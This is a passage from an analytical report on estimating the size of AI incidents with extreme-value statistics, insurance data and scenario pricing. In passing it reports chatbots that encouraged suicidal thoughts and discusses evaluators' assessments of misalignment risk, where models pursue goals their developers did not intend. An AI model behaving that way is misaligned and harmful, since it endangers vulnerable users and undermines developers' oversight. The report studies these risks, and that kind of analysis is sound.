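| 2020 | Cloned voice of a company director, $35 million | Investigators in the United Arab Emirates | – | – |
| 2021 | Zillow's purchases of overpriced homes, $304 million | The company | – | – |
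| 2022 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Face-swapped video call in China, about $0.6 million | Chinese police | – | – |
| 2024 | Fake video conference at the engineering firm Arup, $25.6 million | Hong Kong police | Scam networks using one AI platform, $75 million | Atherton |
| 2025 | Deepfake investment scam in Ontario, nearly $1 million | Atherton | Anthropic's settlement with authors, $1.5 billion | The parties to the lawsuit |
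| 2026, incomplete | Deepfake of a company director in India, $1.1 million | Atherton | Meta settlement over harm to teenagers, $126 million for Iowa | OECD |

The losses in the narrow column do not appear to grow over time. The largest entry is from 2021, when the property company Zillow wrote down the value of homes it had overpaid for after relying on a pricing model. The entries for 2025 and 2026 are about 300 times smaller, although the number of recorded incidents reached a new high.

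| Year | Most deaths, narrow definition | Who reported the case | Other case, broad definition | Who reported the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | – | – | Industrial robot at a Volkswagen plant, 1 | The company |
| 2016 | Tesla on Autopilot in Florida, 1 | Abraham and colleagues | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | Uber test car in Arizona, 1 | Abraham and colleagues | Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air, 189 | Accident investigators |
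| 2019 | Tesla on Autopilot in California, 2 | Prosecutors | Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines, 157 | Accident investigators |
| 2020–2021 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Tesla reportedly on Autopilot in Utah, 1 | State police | – | – |
| 2023 | Suicide in Belgium after conversations with a chatbot, 1 | The man's widow | Missed earthquake warnings in Turkey, unknown | Atherton |
| 2024 | Suicide of a Florida teenager who used a chatbot, 1 | The mother, in a lawsuit | – | – |
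| 2025 | Xiaomi car with driver assistance in China, 3 | The company | – | – |
| 2026, incomplete | Suicide of a Texas teenager after an alleged AI-generated video, 1 | Atherton | US strike on an Iranian primary school, no toll listed | Atherton |

Every value in the narrow column is 1, 2 or 3. The GEV describes a continuous quantity, so it suits this series poorly. A single disputed case can also double or halve a year's maximum. In several of these cases, the link to AI is uncertain. For example, a lawsuit may allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide without a court ever deciding whether it did.

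### How borderline cases move the maximum

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The program followed fixed rules and was not trained on data. A strict definition of AI would exclude it from the series, but many later AI incidents would closely resemble it, with software acting faster than its owners could stop it. If Knight Capital is included, the series starts high, and seven of the eight narrow entries that follow are less than a tenth of the first value.

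The size of an incident can also be debatable. Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with an average of their yearly income, and demanded repayment where the two differed. A court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion and collected about A$751 million. The table uses the amount collected and puts all of it in 2016, when the scheme expanded. Spread over the roughly four years the scheme ran, that amount would be about US$140 million a year, less than a third of Knight Capital's loss.

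The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a system that learned from data, which the tax authority used from 2013 to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. But officials then demanded full repayment over minor errors, and for years the courts upheld this. The government later promised each affected family at least €30,000, which comes to at least €780 million, or roughly $900 million, for the 26,000 families in an early estimate. If an analyst attributed a tenth of the harm to the model, the figure would drop to roughly $90 million, but nothing in the record determines the right share.

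Death counts are even more sensitive to the definition. The AI Incident Database includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Many engineers would call this software ordinary automation. Including the crashes raises the 2018 maximum from 1 death to 189. Including military uses could raise the maxima for other years by much more. The OECD monitor counts attacks by Russian drones with AI guidance as an incident, and Atherton lists the strike on an Iranian school because an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

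Failures to prevent harm are also hard to count. In February 2023 Google's earthquake alert system underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died in the country. If timely warnings would have saved even 1% of them, the failure caused 500 deaths, more than any figure in the table. But the 1% is an assumption, and an analyst who assumes zero gets a maximum of 1 for 2023.

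### One fraud or thousands

The yearly maximum also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. Atherton lists individual victims of AI-assisted scams who lost $13,000 or $14,000, and a platform that served scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. If one group used the same tool to take $14,000 from each of 5,000 people, the yearly maximum would be $14,000 if the analyst counts each victim as a separate incident, or $70 million if the analyst counts all the group's thefts as one. Similarly, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books it had downloaded could count as one incident or as nearly 500,000 incidents of about $3,000 each, one for each work.

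The same question applies to crashes. The US road safety agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of Tesla's Autopilot had apparently played a role. Counting them separately leaves the maxima above unchanged, but their total would exceed every number in the narrow column if they were counted as one design failure. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem how to count repeated failures and harm from one model spread across many users.

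Insurers face a similar choice with cyber losses, and Henderson and colleagues grouped claims that had a common cause. The equivalent rule would be hard to apply to AI, because thousands of unrelated frauds may use the same language model. Grouping by model could therefore count most of a year's AI fraud as one event. Grouping by criminal organisation would require information that victims and journalists rarely have.

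### Incidents that never reach the record

Most entries begin as news stories, so the databases tend to miss incidents that journalists don't cover. The people who know most about a failure also seldom report it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethical incidents and finds that the systems' developers and users report too little.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, although companies had reported at least one collision in every month.

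This is strong evidence against using the database to track how often incidents happen, but weaker evidence against using it for yearly maxima, because news coverage favours the most serious events. Journalists may ignore a scraped bumper, but they widely reported the deaths in the Tesla and Uber crashes. Where AI visibly kills someone, the database probably includes the largest event of the year, even if it misses most of the smaller ones.

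Financial losses are easier to hide. A company that loses money to a faulty model or a cloned voice may have good reasons to keep quiet, or may not know that AI was involved. According to Gibson, a November 2026 Allianz Commercial report on AI losses explains that insurers may record them as cyber, crime, product liability or directors' liability claims. Current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz's *AI Risk* had already described the number of clearly confirmed AI losses as limited.

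Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including claims over allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and misleading statements to shareholders. It expects these cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total. The narrow column has nothing above $1.1 million for 2025 or 2026, so it has probably missed at least one larger loss. Allianz sells insurance and benefits when companies worry about unseen risks, but it is well placed to know whether large claims exist.

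### Counting records

Even a poor series allows a simple check of stationarity. Suppose that the yearly maxima are independent and follow the same distribution. The largest of the first k values is then equally likely to be in any of the k years, so year k sets a new record with probability 1/k. The first year always counts as a record. The chance that six successive years all set records is

1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/720

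and the expected number of records in ten years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. The calculation requires no estimate of ξ and works for tails of any weight, which makes it safer for such data than a test based on averages.

The narrow series for money has eight values and three records, in 2018, 2020 and 2021. A stationary series of eight values would have 2.7 records on average, give or take about one. Using the larger loss from the two columns for each year gives a series of eleven values with three records, in 2012, 2013 and 2025, and the expected number is 3.0. The narrow series for deaths has eight values and three records, in 2016, 2019 and 2025, but the test does not strictly apply to a series with so many ties.

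None of these results contradicts stationarity, but the test would probably miss even rapid growth. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026). If the number of incidents grew that fast while the distribution of their sizes stayed the same, eight successive years would have 3.9 records on average, so three records would be unremarkable with or without such growth. The maxima recorded for the most recent years may also be too low, because large losses can take a long time to become public. The $35 million fraud of early 2020 became public only in October 2021.

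A long run of record-high maxima would not prove that the danger had grown either. Suppose the number of incidents stays constant, but the share that reaches a database rises by half each year, from 5% in the first year to 38% in the sixth. If large and small incidents are equally likely to be recorded, the chance of six record highs in a row is about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 720 under constant reporting. Real growth of 50% a year in incidents would have the same effect, so the maxima alone can't distinguish better reporting from more harm. To do that, an analyst would need separate evidence of how many incidents the database misses and how much people use AI.

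Better reporting affects the yearly maxima less if the largest incidents always became known, which is plausible for deaths in crashes but not for losses inside companies. It also has less effect if most of the incidents it adds are small. MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of all incidents. Hundreds of extra frauds worth a few thousand dollars each would raise the count without changing the maximum, which may be why the narrow series for money shows no growth.

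New laws will change reporting again. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of ten days for reporting a death and fifteen days for most other serious incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical incidents, and New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the New York law would have covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. No incident in the two narrow columns comes close to that threshold. If the new requirements reveal losses that would otherwise have gone unreported, the yearly maxima could jump when the laws take effect, even if AI systems cause no more harm than before.

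## What the method gives for AI incidents when use and capability grow

The trial series in the previous section can't support a GEV fit, so the estimate below uses invented inputs in place of the missing numbers. It illustrates how the method's result depends on those inputs and is not a forecast.

### An illustrative estimate

Choose a size u above which incidents usually become known, such as a loss of $10 million. Let N be the expected number of incidents above u over the whole horizon. Suppose that their sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α, so an incident above u exceeds a larger size x with probability (x/u)^(−α). The median size of the largest incident then follows in four steps:

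1. The expected number of incidents larger than x is N × (x/u)^(−α).
2. If incidents happen independently, the chance that none is larger than x is exp[−N × (x/u)^(−α)]. This is also the probability that the largest incident is at most x.
3. The median is the x for which this probability is one half, which means that N × (x/u)^(−α) = ln 2.
4. Solving for x gives x = u × (N/ln 2)^(1/α).

For a single year, the expression in step 2 is a GEV distribution with ξ = 1/α. The calculation is therefore the same as for yearly maxima, except that the parameters are assumed instead of fitted.

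If ten incidents a year exceed u for twenty years, N is 200. With α at 1.5, a slightly lighter tail than the 1.4 for terrorist attacks, the median for the largest incident is about 44u, or $440 million. If the yearly number instead starts at ten and grows by 50% a year, as reports of AI incidents did from 2022 to 2024, N is about 66,000 and the median is about 2,100u, or $21 billion.

| Incidents above u | α | Median of the largest | Size with a 5% chance of exceedance |
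|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every year | 1.5 | 44u | 250u |
| 10 every year | 1 | 290u | 3,900u |
| 10 at first, growing 50% a year | 1.5 | 2,100u | 12,000u |
| 10 at first, growing 50% a year | 1 | 96,000u | 1,300,000u |

The last column gives the design life level for a 5% risk, found by replacing ln 2 in the formula with −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. With u at $10 million, these levels range from $2.5 billion to $13 trillion.

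With 50% annual growth, the result depends mostly on the years furthest from any data. About 87% of the expected incidents fall in the last five years, including about 22,000 in the final year. If growth stopped after the fifth year, the median for α = 1.5 would be about 120u instead of 2,100u. If growth lasted all twenty years, the median would be about 440u at 30% a year and about 8,900u at 70%.

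Even if the number of incidents stays constant, uncertainty about the tail exponent α makes the estimate of the largest incident very imprecise. The money table in the previous section lists 14 losses, and by the same rule as for the cyber events, an α of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.4 with that many incidents. The 95% range for α is roughly 0.7 to 2.3, so the median of the largest incident could be anywhere from 12u to 2,800u, or from $120 million to $28 billion.

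That range is optimistic, because most of those 14 losses are the largest of their year and some are legal settlements, so they are not a fair sample of incidents above any threshold. A fair sample of 200 incidents would narrow the range to between 28u and 80u. But the constant-rate example takes twenty years to produce 200 incidents, so the estimate would become reasonably precise only at the end of the forecast period.

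The starting rate matters less. If only one incident a year exceeded u instead of ten, the median would fall from 44u to about 9u. An incident database that misses most cases therefore distorts the estimate less than a wrong growth rate or α, provided it misses large and small incidents equally often.

### Dividing incidents by use

If growing use explains most of the growth in incidents, the natural covariate is exposure, the amount of use in year t (E_t). The expected number of incidents that year is then r_t × E_t, where r_t is the number of incidents per unit of use. Summing over the horizon gives N. Several papers from 2026 have tried to measure r_t and mostly find that it is falling.

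Self-driving cars have the best exposure data, because companies that test them in California must report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found that between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of recorded incidents stayed about the same while incidents per million miles fell. They attributed the incidents to more driving rather than worsening safety. But the fall was not statistically significant, since a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

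Nobody publishes a measure of chatbot use equivalent to miles driven for cars. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) pieced together an estimate for conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

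| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots thus became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The estimate depends heavily on data from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its successive models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots. After making rough allowances for error, they estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trends were too close to call.

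OpenAI's data also suggest that r_t doesn't fall smoothly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops followed model updates. A trend line fitted to the earlier months would not have predicted them, nor would it predict an update that made the responses worse.

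The broadest attempt is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built an index of incidents and an index of use for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of misuse. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending.

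Over the two years, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. With any one component left out, the fall was still between 69% and 89%. But there are only three yearly values, and the incident index mixes actual harm with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped.

The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Misuse per message could have fallen by more, since OpenAI may have become better at detecting it.

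Exposure is hardest to measure for deliberate attacks, which could cause some of the largest losses. Criminals do not report how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified.

Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes by counting how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and giving older bookmarks less weight. After they adjusted for this measure and for media attention, incidents jumped to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. Bookmarks are a weak guide to the number of fakes. Even if they were a good one, the jump would mean that the relationship between exposure and incidents had changed, and a model with exposure as its only covariate would have missed that change.

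### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in incidents per use is weak evidence about the size of those incidents. They argue separately that the largest losses are rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

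These examples are weak evidence of a heavier tail because they are a few selected cases, some still unproven, and the largest loss in the previous section's narrow series dates from 2021. As with data breaches, losses could also be getting larger because there are more incidents. If α is 1.5, having 3.8 times as many incidents raises the median largest loss by a factor of 2.4.

Trout and colleagues make a better argument from how companies use AI. Companies are giving agents more consequential tasks, and the agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. Three providers also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many companies at once, which would violate step 2's assumption that incidents are independent. If an analyst groups those losses into one event, N falls, but that event may be far larger than any in the sample used to estimate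 α.

### Forecasting use and capability

N depends on use and on incidents per use in every future year, and even a perfect record of exposure covers only the years up to now. An engineer who models rainfall as depending on temperature can take future temperatures from climate models, but there is no comparably tested model of how much people will use AI.

Past growth in use is a poor substitute for a forecast. The usage index grew by roughly 350% a year. Ten more years at that pace would make use over two million times as large, so growth has to slow, but three yearly values can't show when. r_t is no easier to forecast. Suppose use grows by 40% a year for twenty years, starting from ten incidents a year with α = 1.5. The table shows how the result depends on the yearly fall in incidents per use.

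| Yearly fall in incidents per use | Expected number of incidents | Median of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,900 | 310u |
| 20% | 720 | 100u |
| 30% | 170 | 39u |

Each difference of ten percentage points in the safety trend changes the median about threefold. Even four years of mileage data for self-driving cars were not enough to show whether incidents per mile were falling.

A more capable system can do more damage in a single incident, which is a reason to choose capability over use as the covariate. One common measure of capability is task length, which the AI Security Institute uses for cyber tasks. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. After twenty years at that rate, a task length of one hour would grow to more than 100 trillion years. The measure would stop being meaningful long before then, so a relationship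 between task length and losses could not be extended over the whole horizon.

The pace of improvement is also changing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have underestimated the covariate within a year. Outsiders can't easily build a better forecast from this assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

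### Losses that begin at a threshold

A covariate helps only if its relationship to losses in the record still holds at covariate values outside the record. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a simple mathematical model in which that relationship does not hold. A control parameter c stands for something like a system's computing power, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays close to a safe state, with zero loss, until c passes a critical value c*. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a different one.

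In one version of the model, the distance of this jump grows in proportion to (c − c*)^m, where m is 1/2 in Perrier's main example. If the loss is proportional to the distance raised to the power p, then

loss ∝ (c − c*)^(mp)

Very large losses occur only when c is far above c*, so the tail of the losses depends on how c is distributed. If the excess of c over c* has a power-law tail with exponent k, the losses have a tail exponent of k/(mp). For example, k = 2, m = 1/2 and p = 4 give α = 1. If the excess is exponentially distributed, the same m and p give losses that follow a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law. So in this version, crossing the threshold is not enough to produce a power-law tail.

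Perrier also treats the probability of a very large loss as practically the same as the probability of crossing the threshold. In the version above, the probability of crossing is only an upper limit on the probability of a very large loss, because many crossings cause modest losses. The model contains no data and gives no way to locate c* for a real system. It does show that a system close to producing enormous losses can have a long record of zero losses. Neither a GEV nor a regression on c could detect this from the zeros.

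Crossing a threshold can also make an extreme loss much more likely while having little effect on the median. In the constant-rate example with α = 1.5, a loss above 10,000u has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance in twenty years. Suppose that AI systems cross a threshold after ten years, and that a new type of incident, always larger than 10,000u, then happens once every fifty years on average. The chance of a loss above 10,000u in the twenty years rises to about 18%, while the median of the largest incident rises only from 44u to 55u.

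Evaluators' judgements about current models suggest that thresholds of some kind deserve attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend, was low, but listed as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

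Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it is one informed opinion about one company's models. If the review is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is poor evidence about more capable models, because developers are working to remove the condition that kept the risk low. Grilo's argument from the frequency of smaller disasters has the same weakness.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic chose that threshold for its safety policy, and it is unrelated to a jump like the one in Perrier's model. Still, METR could not determine whether the models had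 crossed it, even with extensive access to internal data.

### Fewer accidents with a heavy tail

AI incidents could also become less dangerous as people learn from them. Trout and colleagues give the example of anaesthesia in the United States, where insurers and doctors pooled data on malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. But an anaesthetist's mistake usually harms a single patient, so this success is weak evidence about technologies in which one failure can harm thousands.

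Nuclear power is a closer comparison. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and expressed their damage in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. They measured exposure by the number of reactors in operation. The yearly rate of accidents that cost at least $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped further after Chernobyl in 1986. It then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor, or about one accident a year worldwide.

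The sizes of the accidents also changed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to new control-room simulators, emergency instructions and methods for finding weaknesses. Among accidents above the $20 million threshold, the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the distribution of damage had a much heavier tail for the later accidents, with an α of about 0.55, than for the earlier ones, whose tail was exponential. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database.

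Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms prevented moderate accidents while extreme ones became more frequent. The data support the first part better than the second. They compared 44 accidents before 1980 with 59 after, and a difference this large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time. However, they chose 1980 partly because the data appeared to change there, which makes the result look stronger than it is. More complete reporting of small accidents after Three Mile Island could also have lowered the median. It may also be luck that none of the 44 earlier accidents was like Fukushima. Still, the data show no sign that three decades of reforms made the tail lighter.

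The largest accidents may not belong to that tail. The radiation releases at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym form a cluster well above the power law that describes smaller releases. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point, one failure sets off others and operators lose control. The evidence against a single power law is moderate for radiation (p = 0.04) and weaker for financial damage (p of about 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) combines the two and concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings. If so, they involve a threshold within the accident itself, and an α estimated from smaller accidents will be too high.

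Wheatley and colleagues used an even heavier tail for accidents costing more than $1.1 billion. They estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years. They used the same reasoning as the derivation above, with about ln 2 such accidents expected in each period. They warn of "tremendous" uncertainty, even though they had decades of records, a countable number of reactors and a technology that changed slowly.

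Safety engineers had underestimated this tail. They usually list possible sequences of failures and assign a probability and a loss to each. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), losses calculated this way become vanishingly rare above $1 billion. The accident record instead follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper limit.

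A similar change in AI incidents could make safety appear to improve while the worst case became worse. Suppose that, in the illustrative estimate, better safeguards prevent 90% of incidents but α falls from 1.5 to 1. An analyst who tracked only incidents per unit of use would report a tenfold improvement. The median size of the largest incident over twenty years would also drop, from 44u to 29u. But the size with a 5% chance of being exceeded would rise from 250u to 390u, and the size with a 1% chance would rise from about 730u to 2,000u.

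### Short horizons and familiar harms

Growth has little effect on the result over a short horizon. With α = 1.5 and ten incidents in the first year, the median of the largest incident over two years is 9.4u at a constant rate and 10.9u with 50% growth. The uncertainty about α also matters less. The range of α estimated from 14 incidents gives medians from about 4u to 110u over two years, a factor of 25, compared with more than 200 over twenty years. The two-year range is still wide, but it narrows quickly with more incidents, and an analyst can check the forecast soon enough to correct it.

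Such an estimate is most useful for harms that already happen often, where use can be counted and the size of each event has a natural limit. Collisions of self-driving cars in California, where a single car can kill only a limited number of people, come closest to meeting these conditions. The estimate would not cover a faulty update that affected a whole fleet at once, because the crashes would not be independent.

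Insurers could use similar estimates for ordinary losses, since most of their policies last a year. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on how much a customer uses AI as well as on its revenue or number of employees. They also recommend that insurers test AI systems directly instead of relying only on past claims, because a customer's risk can change considerably before its policy is renewed.

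The constant-rate figures can also serve as a rough minimum for longer plans, unless there is good reason to expect fewer incidents or a lighter tail. In the example, even an α of 2.3 gives a median of 12u, so a planner who prepares only for losses of a few times u is probably underprepared. The estimate provides no corresponding maximum. For example, a cyberattack that uses a newly capable model to exploit unknown flaws in widely used software has no past losses from which to estimate α and no measured exposure from which to estimate N.

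## Pricing imagined scenarios when there is no loss record

Insurers already have to decide what to charge for AI losses that have never happened, and many are declining to cover them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large a single loss could be, and they can't see which models their customers run or what they use them for. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

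CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing loss figures. The database would help most with small, frequent losses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the main proposal is instead to describe the event in detail and ask insurers what it would cost them. The US government has done this for terrorism every year since 2017.

### An imaginary attack every year

After September 2001, businesses could hardly buy terrorism insurance at any price. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. There have been too few attacks to show what the programme might cost, so each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to calculate what they would lose in it.

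The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets the attack in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Terrorists seize a cargo jet full of fuel and blow it up about 70 metres above the ground. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centers and an electricity substation. Insurers must assume complete destruction within 100 metres, 50% property damage from there to 300 metres, and 25% from 300 to 500 metres. At the same moment, malware shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and the rest after a week.

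The table gives the insurers' combined answers for four years. The first two years come from the 2024 edition of the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, and the last two come from the 2026 edition.

| Year of the exercise | Setting | Estimated insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion |
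| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn | $14.6 billion |

These totals differ because the Treasury chose different attacks, so they can't be treated as a series of yearly maxima or used to tell whether terrorism is becoming more dangerous. Nearly 90% of the Ashburn total comes from the cloud outage. That part may be too high for any single outage, because the Treasury told each insurer to pick whichever provider would cost it the most, and insurers may have picked different providers. The total leaves out uninsured losses, fines and legal liability.

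The choice of scenario matters even more in the largest case the Treasury has examined. For its 2024 report, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office used commercial terrorism models to estimate losses from two attacks on Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant north of New York City. The estimates treat the plant as still running. A jet crashing into a reactor without a large release of radiation would cause $3.9 billion in property losses. If attackers disabled the safety systems and the wind carried radioactive material south over the city's suburbs and beyond, property losses outside the plant would be $240.8 billion, about 62 times as much.

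Earlier models of a nuclear disaster gave quite different results. A 1957 government study put the worst case for a similar site at about $7 billion and 3,400 deaths. After inflation, that loss is roughly a third of the 2024 figure. The 2024 model predicts only 24 immediate deaths among workers, because it assumes much of the population would evacuate. The Federal Insurance Office warns against treating such results as rigid estimates. No real event has tested the insurers' answers, since the government has never certified an attack under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

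The exercise also provides no probabilities, because the US Treasury asks insurers what the Ashburn attack would cost them but not how likely it is. One insurers' association told the Treasury that terrorism is fundamentally uninsurable, partly because insurers can't predict when attacks will happen.

Commercial cyber models attach probabilities to losses. The Federal Insurance Office used one to run 10,000 simulations of a self-spreading ransomware attack on a common operating system. The model estimated a 100-year loss of $3.3 billion and a 1,000-year loss of $49 billion for a group of 61 insurers. More simulations would make these figures more precise, but they wouldn't test the model's assumption about how often such attacks happen.

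### Adding imagined events to the estimate

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) turns the exercise into a general method for estimating AI risk. The method is meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined in detail and those that nobody has imagined yet. Unimagined events can later be imagined, and events in either group can happen, but an event never moves back to an earlier group.

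Each round of the method moves one event from the unimagined group to the imagined one:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who set insurance prices, estimate how often such an event would happen (λ, in events per year) and its average loss (m).
3. The agency adds λ × m to the total for all earlier scenarios and for the losses on record, publishes the result and starts again.

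The total is an estimate of the average yearly loss from every event that someone has observed or imagined. For example, suppose recorded AI losses average $200 million a year and underwriters have priced three scenarios.

| Imagined event | Estimated frequency | Loss | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | Once in 50 years | $15 billion | $300 million |
| Self-spreading attack | Once in 200 years | $40 billion | $200 million |
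| Collapse of several power grids | Once in 1,000 years | $240 billion | $240 million |

The scenarios add $740 million a year to the $200 million estimated from recorded losses alone, for a total of $940 million a year. Such losses could take a long time to appear in the record, because even the self-spreading attack has only a 50% chance of happening within 139 years.

Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who writes no scenarios but still happens to take account of a share π of each imagined risk. The analyst's estimate then differs from the full one by

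Σ (π_k − 1) × λ_k × m_k

where k runs over the scenarios. Each term is negative unless π_k is 1, so the history-only estimate is too low. In the example, an analyst with a π of 0.25 for every scenario misses $555 million a year. The analyst will also expect losses to vary less than they should.

This result follows almost by definition, because the formula compares the history-only estimate with the underwriters' estimate and not with the truth. If the underwriters put every imagined event at ten times its real frequency, the true average in the example is $274 million a year, which is much closer to the history-only estimate of $200 million than to the underwriters' $940 million. Whenever the underwriters overstate the frequencies by more than a factor of two, an analyst with a π of zero comes closer to the truth. An error of that size would not be surprising, since Stephen Clare accepted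 that an estimate of extinction risk from war might have been ten times too high, even though it drew on two centuries of data.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on losses from an event that hasn't happened. They add an error term to each loss estimate but assume it averages zero, so it makes the total less precise without biasing it. If underwriters tend to err in the same direction, the total will be wrong however many scenarios they price. The method also needs each kind of event to have a finite average loss, and the power laws fitted to wars and cyber events don't have one.

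### When the history-only analyst catches up

The advantage of writing scenarios shrinks if people imagine catastrophes anyway. Carpenter and colleagues let π rise from a starting value π_1 towards a maximum π_max at a speed ψ. Their printed formula doesn't start at π_1, but a small correction makes it match the result they describe:

π_r = π_max − (π_max − π_1) × e^(−ψ(r − 1))

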